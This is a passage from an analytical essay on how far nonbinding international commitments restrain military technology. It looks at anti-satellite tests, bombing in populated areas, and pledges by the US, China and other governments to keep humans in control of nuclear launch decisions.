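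No state is known to have carried out a destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the pledge. Before the pledge, China (2007), the United States (2008), India (2019) and Russia (2021) had each destroyed one satellite, or about one every four years. At that rate, three years without a test would happen by chance about 45 percent of the time. Russia and China have acted consistently with a pledge they refused to join, but so far this is very little evidence that the pledge influenced them.

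In November 2022 more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, but Russia, China and Israel did not. The endorsing states agreed to restrict or refrain from using such weapons "as appropriate" when they may be expected to harm civilians. The Pentagon had published its own plan to reduce civilian harm three months earlier, so the declaration asked the United States for something close to its existing policy. In 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, was planning to close the offices that carried out the plan. Russia in Ukraine and Israel in Gaza have carried out some of the heaviest bombing of towns since 2022. The United States supplied many of Israel's bombs, and the declaration does not clearly forbid such transfers.

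### Human control of nuclear weapons

A promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is the most favourable case for a norm on military AI. Only nine states have the weapons, the idea of a machine starting a nuclear war horrifies almost everyone, and there is no civilian market for launch systems. Leaders also have reasons of their own to keep the decision. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow launch by machine, although they have not formally renounced it. The promise is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, so conformity is likely but would be weak evidence of the norm's influence.

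The American draft of the Political Declaration, published in February 2023, included a promise about nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. The objections came from other signatories rather than the nuclear powers. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of them thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. A rule that only nine states could break was poorly suited to a text written for as many states as possible.

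China moved in the other direction, toward endorsing human control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had disclosed China's refusal to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. In September 2024, Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China had declined to sign the Seoul summit text, which included that commitment. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

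China may simply have preferred a conversation with Washington to a summit run by American allies. But the two texts also differ in content. The Seoul text covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision. The Biden–Xi statement would therefore allow software to replace officers like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that an early-warning system's report of incoming American missiles was false. A leader would still make the final decision, but would base it on a warning that no person had questioned.

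The table uses statements collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| Government | Main statement | Human control of the decision | Human control of the information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Yes | Yes |
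| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| China | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Russia | Report for the 2026 NPT review | Human judgment has a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN, and endorsement of the Seoul text | Yes | Yes |

When Depp wrote in March 2024, neither India nor Pakistan had made such a statement. The promise has spread, but mostly among governments that would lose nothing by making it.

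In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI, but it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "predictability" in international agreements, saying that international law does not define them. Depp expected resistance from Russia because it champions nuclear systems that make it less clear whether humans are in control. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system built in case an American attack killed the leadership. Once switched on, it was meant to look for signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, and then to pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Humans were still in the loop, but an automatic system determined when they received that authority. A state that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might want more automation, and that would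 test the norm of human control.

The American position on human control of nuclear weapons has lasted through a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president's nuclear decisions and executing them. In a June memorandum, Trump rescinded Biden's similar instruction to agencies, but Congress had already declared in its 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

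Both governments have been more willing to state the principle of human control over nuclear weapons than to vote for it. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. According to Klare, the resolution called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans have ultimate control over nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

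The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that two members of Congress asked Trump in September 2026 to get a commitment on nuclear launches from Xi. The summit later that month produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's list does not mention human control of nuclear weapons.

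The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not say which actions are major or what a human has to do. China is not known to have confirmed his account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

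The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting human control into practice. None of them seems likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch systems, so even in the easiest case other governments have to take the promise of human control on trust.

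### Are the treaty cases still relevant?

Compared with a landmine ban, a commitment about military software is vaguer, has no legal force, covers a more useful technology, and can be breached less visibly. These are reasons to doubt that lessons from landmines apply to software, but the lack of legal force matters less for an engaged non-signatory than for a member. The Mine Ban Treaty never bound the United States, whose restraint on mines rested on domestic law and presidential policy, much as its restraint on military AI does now.

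The Arms Trade Treaty is much closer to the AI texts than the landmine ban is, so it is a better guide to how AI commitments will work.

The nonbinding precedents fit the treaty record fairly well. States kept the promise on anti-satellite tests, which was easy to check and required little of them. They broke the one on critical infrastructure, where attacks were useful and hard to prove. A few cases cannot establish a rule, and the anti-satellite record is short, but these cases suggest that at least some lessons from treaties carry over to nonbinding commitments and to software.

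Two lessons from the weapons treaties don't apply well to nonbinding commitments about software. Allies restrained the United States partly because treaties they had joined forbade them to help with banned weapons, but a state that endorses a nonbinding text takes on no such duty. The two weapons bans also made restraint hard to reverse by requiring members to destroy their stockpiles, whereas an army that deletes a program can restore it from a copy.

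The closest equivalent for software is habit. Bower argued that American forces could not easily return to using mines once they had stopped training with them. With AI, habit may work against the norm, because an American corps that relies on Maven would have to rebuild a much larger targeting staff before it could do without the software.
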